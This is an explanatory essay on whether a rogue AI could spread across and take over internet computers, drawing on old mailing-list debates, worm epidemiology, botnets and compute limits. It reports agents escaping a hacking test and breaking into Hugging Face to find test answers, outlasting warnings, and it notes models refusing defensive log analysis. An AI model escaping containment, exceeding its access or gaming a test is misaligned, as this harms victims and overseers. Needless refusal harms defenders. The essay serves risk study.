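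So far, AI in 2026 looks more like the case where hardware is short. The leaders of most major AI companies have said publicly that they want more chips than they can buy. In May, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI models was growing 3.4-fold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold. Leitl had in mind a neglected resource, not chips already running other people's AI.

But no single project owns most of them. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (December 2025) put the world's stock of AI computing power at the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s, a leading Nvidia chip of 2022. The largest data centers each held the equivalent of about 300,000, less than 2% of the total, and Epoch AI thought a significant fraction of the stock could be idle for long periods. If there is an overhang, then, a large part of it is in other companies' data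 centers, whereas people on the lists mostly worried about home computers.

### "Show a coherent plan"

The argument about home computers intensified in April 2002 over the file-sharing program Kazaa. Bradbury (2002), in *SECURITY*, passed on a genuine report that Kazaa's licence terms gave a company called BDE the right to use its customers' "unused computing power and storage space" without paying them, though he half suspected the report was an April Fool's joke. According to the newspaper story *KaZaA users brace for hijack*, BDE had told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that "The world is full of unused computing power" and planned to sell it to businesses. Bradbury worried that a rogue AI might develop on a private network of this kind.

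Several million computers did not worry Atkins if nobody had a workable plan for making an AI out of them, especially given the delays in sending messages between them (latency). She did not believe that spare computing power was enough to create a superintelligence, let alone suddenly, and she asked Leitl to "show a coherent plan" for how it could be. She allowed that a really good team with a well-designed seed AI might do something with such a network, but she thought the delays would keep the result from being very impressive.

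Leitl replied the same day that he didn't know whether the spare capacity was sufficient, and that he thought people were "currently very probably safe". But he answered the point about delays by arguing that much of the work of creating a superintelligence splits into parts that don't depend on each other. He compared it to Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates how proteins fold, in which a home computer works by itself for about a day and then connects briefly to send its results.

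For work that is harder to divide among computers, Leitl suggested giving each machine more to do between messages. Suppose the AI is a three-dimensional block of artificial neurons, each connected mainly to its neighbours, and every computer simulates one cube of it. Only the neurons on a cube's surface exchange messages with other machines. A cube with sides twice as long has eight times as many neurons but four times the surface, so the traffic per neuron falls by half. This helps only if most connections are short and each computer is powerful enough to simulate the bigger cube.

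Finally, he said he had future machines in mind. He correctly expected much faster home connections, but he also expected processors to run at well over 10 gigahertz within about a decade, which did not happen.

### Six million cable modems

According to Leitl's figures for 2002, the United States had about 6 million computers on cable modems, each able to send up to 40 kilobytes a second, with delays of a few tens of milliseconds on the local part of the network. Together they could send 240 gigabytes a second. Leitl did not calculate this total, and it is misleading because no single machine can send or receive at anything like that rate. If one computer needs a one-megabyte result from another before it can continue, it waits 25 seconds at 40 kilobytes a second, and the other machines in the network can't shorten the wait.

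The combined computing power of captured machines is useful for tasks that can be split into independent parts. Six million machines can test six million different protein shapes without communicating with each other. Reasoning through a problem is often harder to split up, because each step uses the result of the one before. If every step has to wait 30 milliseconds for a message, a million steps in sequence involve more than eight hours of waiting, however many computers take part.

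Even with instant messages there is a limit, known as Amdahl's law after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If a share s of a job has to run in sequence and N machines divide the rest among them, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N).

When 1% of the work is sequential, 100 machines finish the job about 50 times as fast as one machine, and six million finish it just under 100 times as fast. Nearly all of the extra hardware is wasted, and in practice delays reduce the speedup further.

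The argument continued years later on the web forum LessWrong, where one critic of the takeover scenario doubted that 100 randomly chosen computers on the internet would give even ten times the useful power of one for most interesting problems. By Amdahl's formula, a tenfold speedup from 100 computers means that about 9% of the work is sequential, which is not an extreme assumption. Colleagues in machine learning had also told the critic that their methods ran badly in parallel, because a good learning method must repeatedly combine what it finds in different parts of the data.

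A defender of the scenario replied that what mattered was whether some number of badly connected machines, however inefficient, would be enough to keep the AI going, and that the AI could also earn money and rent better ones. This is a reasonable answer about survival, but it doesn't support the claim that capturing computers makes the AI more intelligent. The critic pointed out that an AI that improves itself more slowly than human civilization does is much less of a threat.

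In another exchange, someone proposed running the AI as millions of separate minds that cooperate like the members of an organization, instead of as a single mind. Companies and governments coordinate through human speech, which carries at most a few kilobits a second, and the internet is vastly faster. The objection was that communication is only one of the things that limit an organization, so people who could talk 400,000 times as fast would not get 400,000 times as much done. The objection seems right, but a society of copies still suits the internet much better than one enormous brain, and is closer to how AI companies run their models today.

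### What the models of 2026 run on

Captured computers could help a present-day AI by running more copies of it or by training a better version. The hardware needed to run a copy depends on the model's size. Kimi K2.6, the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download) on Epoch AI's index in May 2026, has about a trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They take up 500 gigabytes when compressed.

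An AI model has to read its parameters from memory again for each token it writes. Epoch AI found that moving this data limits the model's speed more than the arithmetic does. Adding processors over a slow link therefore does little to speed up a single copy. In November, Epoch AI introduced an index that rates chips by their memory and the links between them as well as by arithmetic. By that index, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

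Links inside a data center are much faster than home connections. In one of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, each chip can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others, according to *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026). That is almost four times the combined bandwidth of all the cable modems in Leitl's example. Home connections have improved since then, and Epoch AI gives 60 megabits a second as a typical upload speed. This is nearly 190 times Leitl's figure of 40 kilobytes a second, but still 120,000 times slower than the chip in the rack.

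The biggest open-weight models are made for such equipment. Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and that its successor, K3.1 Pro, takes up 1.56 terabytes. Spheron, which rents out chips, ran K3.1 Pro on one server with eight Nvidia B300 chips. AMD describes a similar setup for K3, using eight of its own chips with 288 gibibytes of fast memory each. The developer, Moonshot, recommends 64 or more chips for serious use and has published no minimum, according to the hosting company Northflank.

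Smaller models need much less hardware. GMI Cloud lists 2026 open-weight models that run on a single RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. It also says that a 32-billion-parameter model on one data-center chip can handle most of the work its customers use Kimi K2.6 for. That is a vendor's judgment, but it fits Epoch AI's expectation that small, cheap models will quickly catch up with today's best. Home computers are therefore becoming more useful to an AI, as Leitl predicted, though each would run a complete small model rather than a piece of a giant one.

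Running a thousand copies of a small model can get a lot of work done, but it does not enable any copy to solve harder problems. Cotra's estimate for Anthropic suggests that extra workers also speed up research less than one might expect.

### Training over the internet

Training a better model is harder to spread across many computers than running copies of one. During training, the chips work through a batch of data, make a small change to the parameters and share it with all the other chips before continuing. They do this several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Epoch AI calculated that home computers connected at 60 megabits a second and using the simplest method would need about eight days to exchange a single update for a model with 671 billion parameters. The full training run of about 235,000 updates would take 5,000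 years.

Researchers have found ways around much of this. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains on its own for up to 500 steps before synchronizing with the others, and the resulting model is only slightly worse. That alone would cut the 5,000 years of communication to ten. Other methods round off the numbers or send only the most important changes. Some give each computer just one part of the model, which creates an exact modern counterpart to Leitl's point about surfaces and volumes. Doubling a model's width quadruples the computing but only doubles the traffic between its parts, so slow links matter less for larger models.

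These savings require extra computing power, and more of it as the number of sites grows. Going from one site to eight wastes about a third of the computing power. If the trend continues, 10,000 sites would need six times as much computing as one data center to reach the same result. Epoch AI nevertheless concluded that slow connections probably won't prevent much larger training runs over the internet, and that good engineering can handle unreliable and mismatched computers. Rogers's description of the internet as "totally inadequate" was fair in 2001 but would be too strong today.

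Projects that train models over the internet are still small. At the end of 2025, the largest training runs of this kind had used about a thousandth as much computing power as the leading models. They had been growing twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for the leading models, but Epoch AI didn't expect them to catch up this decade. According to 0G, a company with a competing method, a March 2026 paper described Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model trained by contributors who didn't need anyone's approval to join. Kimi K3 has almost 40 times as many parameters.

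Large companies are working on a different version of the problem, connecting a few big data centers. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, presented a Google DeepMind method for training one model across distant sites with less communication and more tolerance for broken hardware. Epoch AI, in *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, sketched a training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, but expected developers to enlarge single sites first. Each site would still contain many tightly linked AI chips, so success there would be little evidence that training could work across home computers.

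Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines better. Much of the work is having a model attempt problems repeatedly, and each attempt is independent of the others. For INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, Prime Intellect used more than 800 contributing nodes to produce the attempts, while other machines did the training. The attempts took four times as much computing power as the training. Leitl had this kind of independent task in mind when he answered Atkins, and it has become an important part of how companies improve their models.

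Even a very large network of computers would take much longer to train a model than the few hours Clemmensen allowed his program. At its peak, Folding@home had more computing power than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined. Epoch AI calculated that a network of that size could train a model on the scale of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, in about 100 days.

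## How fast have real worms spread?

Neither Clemmensen's "few hours" nor Leitl's "minutes" came from a calculation of how fast a program could spread, but real worms provide some evidence. One crossed the internet in 1988, before either list existed, and Code Red and Slammer followed while list members were still arguing.

### Morris, 1988

The Morris worm, named after the Cornell graduate student who wrote it, appeared on the evening of 2 November 1988. The first reports came from several sites at 9 p.m. Eastern time, according to an investigation by the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress (GAO, 1989). By early the next morning, it had reached thousands of computers and most of the country's major research centers.

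Nobody knows how many thousands of computers the worm infected, because no organization was responsible for counting. Newspapers put the number at 6,000. Somebody reportedly got that figure by taking MIT's estimate that 10% of its own machines were infected and applying it to the whole internet, which had about 60,000 computers. But other sites had different proportions of vulnerable machines. A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the network put the total between 1,000 and 3,000.

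Estimates of the worm's size differ much more than the speeds they imply. If it grew steadily from one machine at 9 p.m. to its full size at 6 a.m., it would have doubled about every 54 minutes to reach 1,000 machines, or about every 43 minutes to reach 6,000. The start and end times are guesses, so these figures are only rough averages.

### Code Red and the epidemic equation

Code Red is much better documented. The version that caused the outbreak began spreading at about 10:00 UTC on 19 July 2001, according to CAIDA, a research center that measures internet traffic. It infected more than 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours. At the peak, CAIDA counted more than 2,000 new infections a minute.

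Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, showed that a standard equation for epidemics describes this growth fairly well:

da/dt = K × a × (1 − a)

Here *a* is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, and *t* is time. *K* is the number of new machines that each infected machine infects per hour at the start, when nearly all targets are uninfected. Later, a share *a* of the vulnerable machines that each infected machine reaches already have the worm, so its rate falls to *K* × (1 − *a*), or half the original rate once half the targets are infected.

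The solution is an S-shaped curve,

a = eᴷ⁽ᵗ⁻ᵀ⁾ / (1 + eᴷ⁽ᵗ⁻ᵀ⁾),

where T is the moment at which the worm has infected half of the vulnerable machines. Well before T, growth is almost exponential, with a doubling time of 0.693/K. Well after T, the worm has hardly anything left to infect.

The equation assumes that the number of vulnerable machines stays fixed, ignoring that people repair computers and switch them off. It also assumes that infected machines stay infected, that they all have the same K regardless of connection speed, and that each is equally likely to infect any other machine.

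For Code Red, Staniford and colleagues got a reasonable fit with K = 1.8 per hour, using traffic that reached a single organization, the Chemical Abstracts Service. Using that value in the equation with CAIDA's total of 359,000 machines, a worm that started on one machine would infect half of them in 7.1 hours, at about 17:06 UTC. The fitted curve puts the halfway point at 16:54. At the halfway point, the worm should have been adding about 2,700 machines a minute, which is consistent with CAIDA's "more than 2,000".

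A K of 1.8 means that the worm doubled about every 23 minutes at first. CAIDA's researchers gave a doubling time of 37 minutes, which most later accounts repeat, but that figure fits the day's events less well. Starting from one machine at 10:00, a worm doubling every 37 minutes would have reached the halfway point at about 21:20, but according to Staniford and colleagues, Code Red had stopped growing a few hours before midnight.

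At midnight UTC the worm stopped trying to spread, because its author had built in a time limit. It started again on 1 August, when K was only about 0.7, meaning that infections doubled roughly every hour. The program had not changed, so it must have had fewer machines left to infect. Staniford and colleagues inferred that owners had fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable systems in the eleven days between.

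### Slammer

The Slammer worm, also called Sapphire, began spreading slightly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday, 25 January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) calls it the fastest computer worm in history and estimates that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds (±1 second) in the first minute. Within ten minutes, the worm had infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines.

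Researchers monitoring the Slammer worm recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour. This is a lower bound, because their monitors could not observe every infected machine. Knight (2003), in *"Slammer" worm chokes the internet*, reported the antivirus company McAfee's much higher estimate of 250,000. Of the two estimates, only the usual figure of 75,000 has a published method.

A doubling time of 8.5 seconds gives a K of 0.693/8.5, or about 0.082 per second. If the worm starts on one machine out of N, the time it takes to infect a share *a* of them is

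t = [ln(N − 1) + ln(a/(1 − a))] / K.

For N = 75,000 and a = 0.9, the two logarithms are 11.2 and 2.2, so t is 13.4/0.082, or about 165 seconds. Moore and colleagues also describe the initial rate as 7 infections per machine per minute. Using that rate as K gives 115 seconds, but infections would then double every 6 seconds, not every 8.5. They may have meant seven doublings a minute.

Either way, the equation predicts two to three minutes, but Moore and colleagues reported only that the worm passed 90% within ten minutes. The main reason for the difference is that Slammer sent out copies so aggressively that it "clogged the available bandwidth and interfered with its own growth", as David Moore put it in the San Diego Supercomputer Center's *Sapphire/Slammer Worm Shatters Previous Speed Records for Spreading through the Internet* (2003). The equation assumes that every new infected machine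 adds as much to the spread as the first one did, but once a link is full, infecting more machines behind it doesn't increase the number of copies that get out.

The worm's total traffic levelled off after about three minutes, at roughly what 14,000 infected machines, or about 18% of the 75,000 targets, would have sent at the average early rate. A rough estimate of the effect assumes that growth follows the equation until the worm has infected 18% of its targets, which takes about two minutes, and that total traffic then stays flat. From that point the rate of new infections is K × 0.18 × (1 − a), and reaching 90% takes about another two minutes and twenty seconds. The total is more than four minutes, compared with 165 seconds if growth had followed the equation throughout. Some networks also failed completely under the load, which would have slowed the worm further.

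The number of targets has little effect on the infection time the equation gives, because it appears only inside a logarithm. With Slammer's K, a worm would need a little over four minutes to infect 90% of Clemmensen's 100 million vulnerable computers, only about a minute and a half longer than for 75,000. This result assumes that network links never fill up, so it can make a takeover of the whole internet look easier than it would be. Slammer filled links with fewer than 100,000 machines, by Moore and colleagues' count.

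Many sites were blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, which was quick by ordinary standards, and the traffic was unusually easy to distinguish from other traffic. But the worm had already infected almost every vulnerable machine, so the blocking reduced network congestion without saving any computers. Moore and colleagues concluded that administrators could not conceivably respond by hand to something this fast, and that defences would have to be automatic.

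Slammer caused cash machine failures and cancelled flights by overloading networks and knocking out database servers, although it carried no instructions to damage anything.

### Henson's 8.5 seconds

Leitl (2002), in *Mind-blowing-- How to own the Internet in your spare time*, forwarded the abstract of Staniford and colleagues' paper to the Extropians list on 25 May 2002 with the comment "Sounds useful."

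The Kazaa worm had appeared four days earlier. Bradbury was alarmed until he read that it spread only if people ran it themselves, so it was not a worm by the usual definition.

Slammer entered the discussion of AI in December 2004, in a mailing-list thread. Keith Henson, a list member, had described a very fast computer virus, and other members tried to work out which one he meant. One suggested the "I love you" virus and another Code Red. Henson then searched for "8.5 seconds" and found that it was Slammer (Henson 2004, *The emergence of AI*). He also noticed the figure of 37 minutes for Code Red, which he said "might be slow enough for humans to do something."

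A program doesn't need to be nearly as fast as Slammer to spread faster than people can respond. In July 2001 Code Red doubled only every half hour or so, and people had most of a day to act, but it still infected nearly all the machines it could reach before its own time limit stopped it. Most owners learned of the danger, if at all, after the worm had arrived, and human action had a visible effect only over the following eleven days. Henson was right that people would have no time to act against an AI that spreads like Slammer. He was too optimistic about one that spreads like Code Red, although he said only that people "might" have time to act.

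### From a worm to an AI

This is good evidence for the third claim of the network scenario, that software can spread faster than people can react. But Slammer differed from the scenario's AI in several ways, most of which made it easier for Slammer to spread.

The Slammer worm was 376 bytes long, about the length of a short paragraph of text. The Kimi K2.6 model, at 500 gigabytes, is more than a billion times as large. Sending one copy from a home computer at 60 megabits a second would take 18.5 hours. If each machine with the model sent it to one other at a time, the model would take twelve and a half days to spread from one machine to 75,000. Smaller models would travel faster, and so would copies sent between data centers, where a 10-gigabit-a-second connection would carry the 500 gigabytes in under seven minutes. An AI might instead write a small worm and send that out. The worm could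 spread as fast as Slammer, but the captured machines would run the worm, not the AI.

Slammer was also a fixed program that relied on a single flaw. Microsoft had released a patch for that flaw six months earlier, so the worm could infect only machines whose owners had not installed it. By contrast, the Witty worm, which attacked security software, appeared in March 2004, one day after the flaw it used was announced, and infected about 12,000 machines within half an hour. Its victims were presumably more careful than average, since they had installed security software, but they had hardly any time to patch it.

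Moore and colleagues thought that Slammer's speed also put small groups of machines running the same program at risk. Until then, people had not considered a program with fewer than 20,000 copies on the internet an attractive target for a worm, but a worm as fast as Slammer could reach that many in under an hour. An AI that kept finding new flaws could spread from one such group to the next. The worms are not evidence that an AI could do this, because none of them found a flaw that its author had not supplied.

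The most important difference is that Slammer reached very little of the internet. InternetNews' *The Ever-Expanding Web* reports 317.6 million internet hosts (machines with an assigned name) in January 2005, along with growth rates for earlier years. Working backwards gives about 172 million in January 2003, so Slammer's 75,000 machines were about 0.04% of the total. McAfee's higher estimate comes to 0.15%. The same method gives about 147 million hosts in January 2002, six months after Code Red. These shares are approximate because several computers can share one internet address.

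| Worm | Machines infected | Share of internet hosts | Early doubling time | Time to infect most of its targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris, November 1988 | 1,000 to 6,000 | 2% to 10% | Perhaps 43 to 54 minutes | Probably one night |
| Code Red, July 2001 | 359,000 | About 0.2% | 23 to 37 minutes | 8 to 12 hours |
| Slammer, January 2003 | 75,000 to 250,000 | 0.04% to 0.15% | 8.5 seconds | Under 10 minutes |

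The fastest of the three worms reached the smallest share of the internet. The worm that reached the largest share spread when the internet was a research network and about three quarters of its computers ran some version of the same operating system. Clemmensen's guess of 100 million vulnerable computers would have been about two thirds of all the hosts in the 2002 count. That many machines may well have had some kind of flaw, but no worm came close to infecting that many. Code Red, the largest of the three, infected about one computer for every 280 in Clemmensen's guess.

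Slammer's speed would also have been a problem for an AI that used the machines it captured to think, because the worm jammed the links between them within three minutes. According to a news report that Henson pasted into his message, half of all internet signals were failing to arrive at the height of the attack. Leitl's nucleus, by contrast, might have taken over the net without interrupting service. An AI that depended on the network would have to spread more slowly than Slammer to keep it usable. Judging by Code Red, it could spread a hundred times more slowly and still finish before most people had done anything about it.

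## Could the spread be noticed and undone?

Owners can disconnect, clean and repair infected computers, so even a worm that infects every vulnerable machine in ten minutes needn't be permanent. People who argued for the network scenario gave three reasons why this wouldn't stop a runaway AI: nobody would notice it, people would notice too late, or one surviving copy would be enough to restart the spread. They often didn't separate these claims, but each can be true without the others. Administrators noticed Slammer almost at once, but it was already too late to save the vulnerable machines. The Conficker worm made headlines around the world in 2009, yet years later it was still running on a huge number of computers.

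### A takeover that nobody notices

Leitl wrote in 1998 that a takeover might be "sneaky" and leave service uninterrupted. Two years earlier, Clemmensen suggested that a superintelligence might choose to stay covert by using only computing power that would otherwise go to waste. Both assumed that people look for an intruder when something stops working, as most computer owners did then and still do.

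But an AI that hides in this way also limits how much computing it can do on the machines it captures. Heavy computing uses electricity, produces heat and slows other programs, and a mind spread over many machines would fill the links between them with traffic. A quiet takeover is therefore plausible for an AI that is already very capable and whose main goal is to survive, but much less plausible for Leitl's nucleus, which can become intelligent only by using the captured machines.

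The AI would also have to break in quietly. In the early 2010s, the forum critic who doubted that captured computers would be much use to an AI also doubted that it could break in unnoticed. Any one flaw exists on only some of the world's computers, so a program attacking across the whole network would make many failed attempts. Security researchers already ran decoy computers and watched unused parts of the network to catch such attempts. The defender of the scenario answered that a few hundred machines might be enough. If the AI also avoided any openly threatening move, nobody could persuade the world to disrupt its economy to remove it.

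That answer means dropping the claim that nobody notices. Some people might know about the AI but fail to convince the rest, which is a more believable way for it to survive.

Another critic thought the AI's builders would notice first. An AI must predict what its modified version will do to improve itself safely, and this critic saw no reason why the builders couldn't make the same predictions and discover a plan for world domination in advance. The defender replied that people can notice behaviour but not intentions. The critic's assumption that such predictions are possible hasn't held up well. AI companies in 2026 develop new models by training and testing them, and neither the companies nor the models that help with this work can predict in detail how the new models will behave.

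### The security culture of the time

Whether people notice the spread in time depends partly on how hard the computers are to break into. Sandberg thought the lists underestimated this difficulty. He wrote in October 1996 that computer security was full of holes but "isn't that bad", and that breaking into machines takes time even for a superintelligence. In May 2001, in the argument over Leitl's evolved AI, he called hostile takeovers of network resources "rather uncertain operations, highly dependent on the security culture at the time", and added that this culture was hard to predict.

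Leitl replied that reviewing code helped but wasn't enough, because millions of computers ran nearly identical software, and software fails suddenly instead of gradually. He compared it to a perfectly healthy dog that drops dead when it runs across a certain pattern of tiles in a certain light. He was "rooting for" a worm that would attack Microsoft's software on a scale orders of magnitude larger than the Morris worm, because he thought it would make people take security seriously.

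Code Red, a worm of the kind Leitl had described, appeared eleven weeks later. It attacked Microsoft's web server software and infected at least 60 times as many machines as the Morris worm. In January 2002, Bill Gates told Microsoft's employees to put security ahead of new features. But computer owners were slower to change than Leitl had hoped. Slammer spread a year later through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed six months before, and Conficker appeared in November 2008, about a month after Microsoft had fixed the flaw it used. Sandberg was right that a takeover would depend on people's habits, but for most of that decade those habits made attacks easier.

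The forum critic expected that within 10 to 15 years, better habits and better software would end an AI's chance to take over the world's computers. The critic argued that a correct program stays correct however clever the attacker is, so computer security is not an arms race that the cleverer side always wins. Researchers had already built operating systems and compilers that were mathematically proven to meet their specifications. The critic was willing to bet that within ten years most systems would have no flaws that an attacker could exploit remotely without a user's help.

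The argument is sound for any program that somebody has proved correct, though the proof covers only the properties that were specified. As the defender pointed out, a proof doesn't protect a user who is tricked into running something harmful. The forecast was too optimistic. After its own models broke into another company in July 2026, OpenAI (2026) concluded that advanced models could find and use new ways into real systems without seeing the source code.

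### One surviving copy

Leitl thought in September 2000 that a worm could start again from a single infected machine, and in May 2001 that it could live on as a quiet parasite even in a repaired net. The forum defender later made a stronger claim about an AI. If it left dormant backups, people could shut down every running copy in the world, and it could still return from a single backup they had missed when they switched their networks back on.

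The epidemic equation from the Code Red outbreak gives an idea of when a single copy is enough. Let K again be the number of new machines that each infected machine infects per hour at the start of an outbreak. Let v be the share of the originally vulnerable machines that owners haven't yet repaired, and r the share of infected machines that owners clean each hour. While infections are still rare, their number grows at the rate

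K × v − r

per infected machine. If this is positive, the worm comes back, and if it is negative, the worm dies out.

For Code Red, K was 1.8 per hour. If owners clean an infected machine after a day on average, r is 1/24, or about 0.042, and the worm dies out only if v is below 0.042/1.8, or 2.3%. Owners would have to repair nearly 98% of the vulnerable machines to be safe from one surviving copy. They had repaired a little more than half when Code Red resumed spreading on 1 August.

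This supports the claim for worms, and an AI could do better than a worm. A worm that relies on a single flaw becomes less effective as owners repair it. An AI that found a new flaw would have a new set of vulnerable machines to attack, with v close to 100%.

A surviving AI also needs somewhere to run. The forum critic thought it would be surprising if everything an effective AI needed could fit on one machine. The defender expected computers to become powerful enough for this, and was right about storage. Kimi K2.6 takes up 500 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. A copy could sit there unused for years, but it would do nothing until somebody or something started it on a suitable machine. Running the model takes much more expensive equipment, whose owners are more likely to notice, though smaller models can run on a home computer with a good graphics card.

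### Storm and Conficker

Botnets are the best evidence on how long unwanted software can last, because their operators want to keep the captured machines, whereas most fast worms did nothing to avoid attention. At a Singularity Institute conference in September 2007, James Hughes, who ran a transhumanist think tank, described the Storm botnet as an early example of what a rogue AI might do on the Web (Bailey, 2007, *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*). He said that Storm had infected over 50 million computers and had more computing resources than 500 supercomputers. It also attacked people who tried to interfere with it, by flooding them with traffic.

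Hughes's figure of fifty million was far too high. Brandon Enright, a researcher at the University of California, San Diego, who tracked Storm by communicating with its machines, estimated that it peaked at about 1.5 million in July 2007 and had shrunk to about 160,000 by late October. Only a fraction of those were online at any moment, and that smaller number is the one that matters for computing power. A European research team that also measured Storm from the inside found between 5,000 and 40,000 machines online at once. Hughes's figure was more than 30 times Enright's peak and over a thousand times the most the European team found online at once.

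Storm shrank partly because Microsoft began removing it with the cleanup tool that it sends to Windows users every month. In September 2007 the tool removed Storm from about 274,000 computers within a couple of weeks. This is fairly encouraging about removal, since one company could clean hundreds of thousands of machines with little effort from their owners. But most of those owners had probably never noticed that the program was running on their machines, much like Leitl's parasite. Storm faded out during 2008, when its operators appear to have given up on it, and a botnet that many researchers took for its successor appeared within months.

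Conficker was larger and lasted much longer. It infected millions of computers, and in early 2009 a coalition of software companies, researchers and internet organizations cut its operators off from most of them. The operators eventually abandoned it. But researchers at Delft University of Technology found that nearly a million machines were still infected six years after the coalition stepped in. Several countries had set up national centers to help people clean their computers, but the researchers found no visible effect on how quickly Conficker disappeared.

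The coalition could leave a million infected machines alone because Conficker did little harm without its operators. Defenders usually defeat a botnet by separating the machines from the people who give them orders. The main weakness of the comparison with botnets is that an AI that makes its own decisions has no such people. Defenders would have to clean the infected machines, which they never finished doing with Conficker. Conficker's long survival may exaggerate how hard the cleanup would be, because owners would have a much stronger reason to act against an AI that did serious damage, though not against one that stayed as quiet as Conficker.

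### The intrusion at Hugging Face

None of the intruders on this record could think, but in July 2026 AI models broke into a company's computers without any person telling them to. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could find and exploit software flaws, and had reduced their usual safeguards to see their full ability. The models ran as agents, meaning that each running copy chose and carried out a series of actions on its own. Some of the agents got out of the test environment and onto the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they expected to find the test's answers there.

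The actions that Hugging Face could recover span about four and a half days, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, according to the company's timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that Hugging Face later corrected its wording, because the agents had spent the first two days elsewhere and only about two and a half inside its systems.

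The agents took less than 13 hours to get from a first foothold to control of several clusters (groups of servers that a company manages as one), according to a talk by OpenAI reported in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). They entered on Saturday, 11 July, and Hugging Face cut off their access on Monday, so they controlled those clusters for at least a day.

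Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions, an average of 163 an hour around the clock. Most of them failed, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. This fits Sandberg's remark that breaking into computers takes time even for a superintelligence, although this break-in took less than a weekend. METR counted far more participants than early accounts had suggested. It found that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days and that about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they weren't supposed to have, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

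### Who noticed, and when

People at OpenAI saw signs of trouble more than six weeks before the break-in. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report OpenAI published the same day, except for the date the intrusion ended, which comes from Hugging Face's timeline.

| Date | What people saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and agents on the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July response did not know how much this mattered |
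| 27 June | A security tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to the test | They decided not to stop the test |
| 5 July | Staff found that an intruder had taken control of an internal service | They took it offline, removed the intruder's access and resumed tests two days later |
| 13 July | Hugging Face found an intruder in its systems | It cut off access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face still did not know who was responsible | It told the public and law enforcement |
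| 19 July | A new alarm went off at OpenAI | Staff began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected the alarm to Hugging Face | It told Hugging Face, and the public a day later |

OpenAI learned almost by accident that its models were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. On 17 July it had asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI staff found some Hugging Face login credentials in material the agents had collected, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because the intruder had used them. OpenAI wrote in its first public statement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the activity on OpenAI's own network, but Hugging Face had found and stopped the intrusion on its side a week before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible.

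In this case people did notice, though too late for part of it. The biggest problem was that they misunderstood what they saw. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the June alarm, when staff correctly traced the strange traffic to a hacking test. Such tests are supposed to produce something like strange traffic, so staff had an innocent explanation for it. People on the mailing lists hardly considered this possibility. They imagined an AI clever enough to hide, but these agents could continue for weeks without hiding very well.

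The agents also failed to meet Leitl's condition of leaving service uninterrupted. They overloaded OpenAI's internal service until it stopped working on 4 July, which led staff to the intruder the next day. They were more careful at Hugging Face. An employee who helped write its report told Forlini that whenever the agent made a destructive request to the cloud systems, it asked only for a simulation of the result. Hugging Face had to find the intrusion without an outage to alert it.

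### What AI added to the defence

Hugging Face used a language model to separate real warnings from daily noise in its security records. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), this system connected the signals that revealed the break-in. But the training company TryHackMe reports in *The Agent That Went Rogue* that the system recognized an attack without marking it as urgent or calling the staff on duty. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend slowed its response.

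The agent's failed attempts at Hugging Face made the attack easier to notice, as the forum critic had expected, but they also made it harder to see what the agent had achieved. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face's description of having to connect thousands of weak signals from several systems while the agent kept trying new routes. The route that worked was "hidden inside the noise generated by the thousands of failed ones."

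AI was most useful after the intrusion. Hugging Face had its own agents read the full log of more than 17,000 events, reconstruct the order of the attack and list the credentials the attack had exposed. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried Anthropic's models, but they refused much of the work because the material looked like an attack. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, running on its own machines. A defender facing a much faster intruder might not have time to switch models, and Hugging Face now advises others to have such a model ready.

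OpenAI had a tool that might have prevented the break-in. The tool uses AI to read the reasoning that OpenAI's models write before they act, and warns staff when that reasoning looks dangerous. It monitored most of the company's coding agents but not the hacking test. OpenAI says that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, since many of the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI had improved the system using what it learned from this incident, so it may be less effective against a different intrusion.

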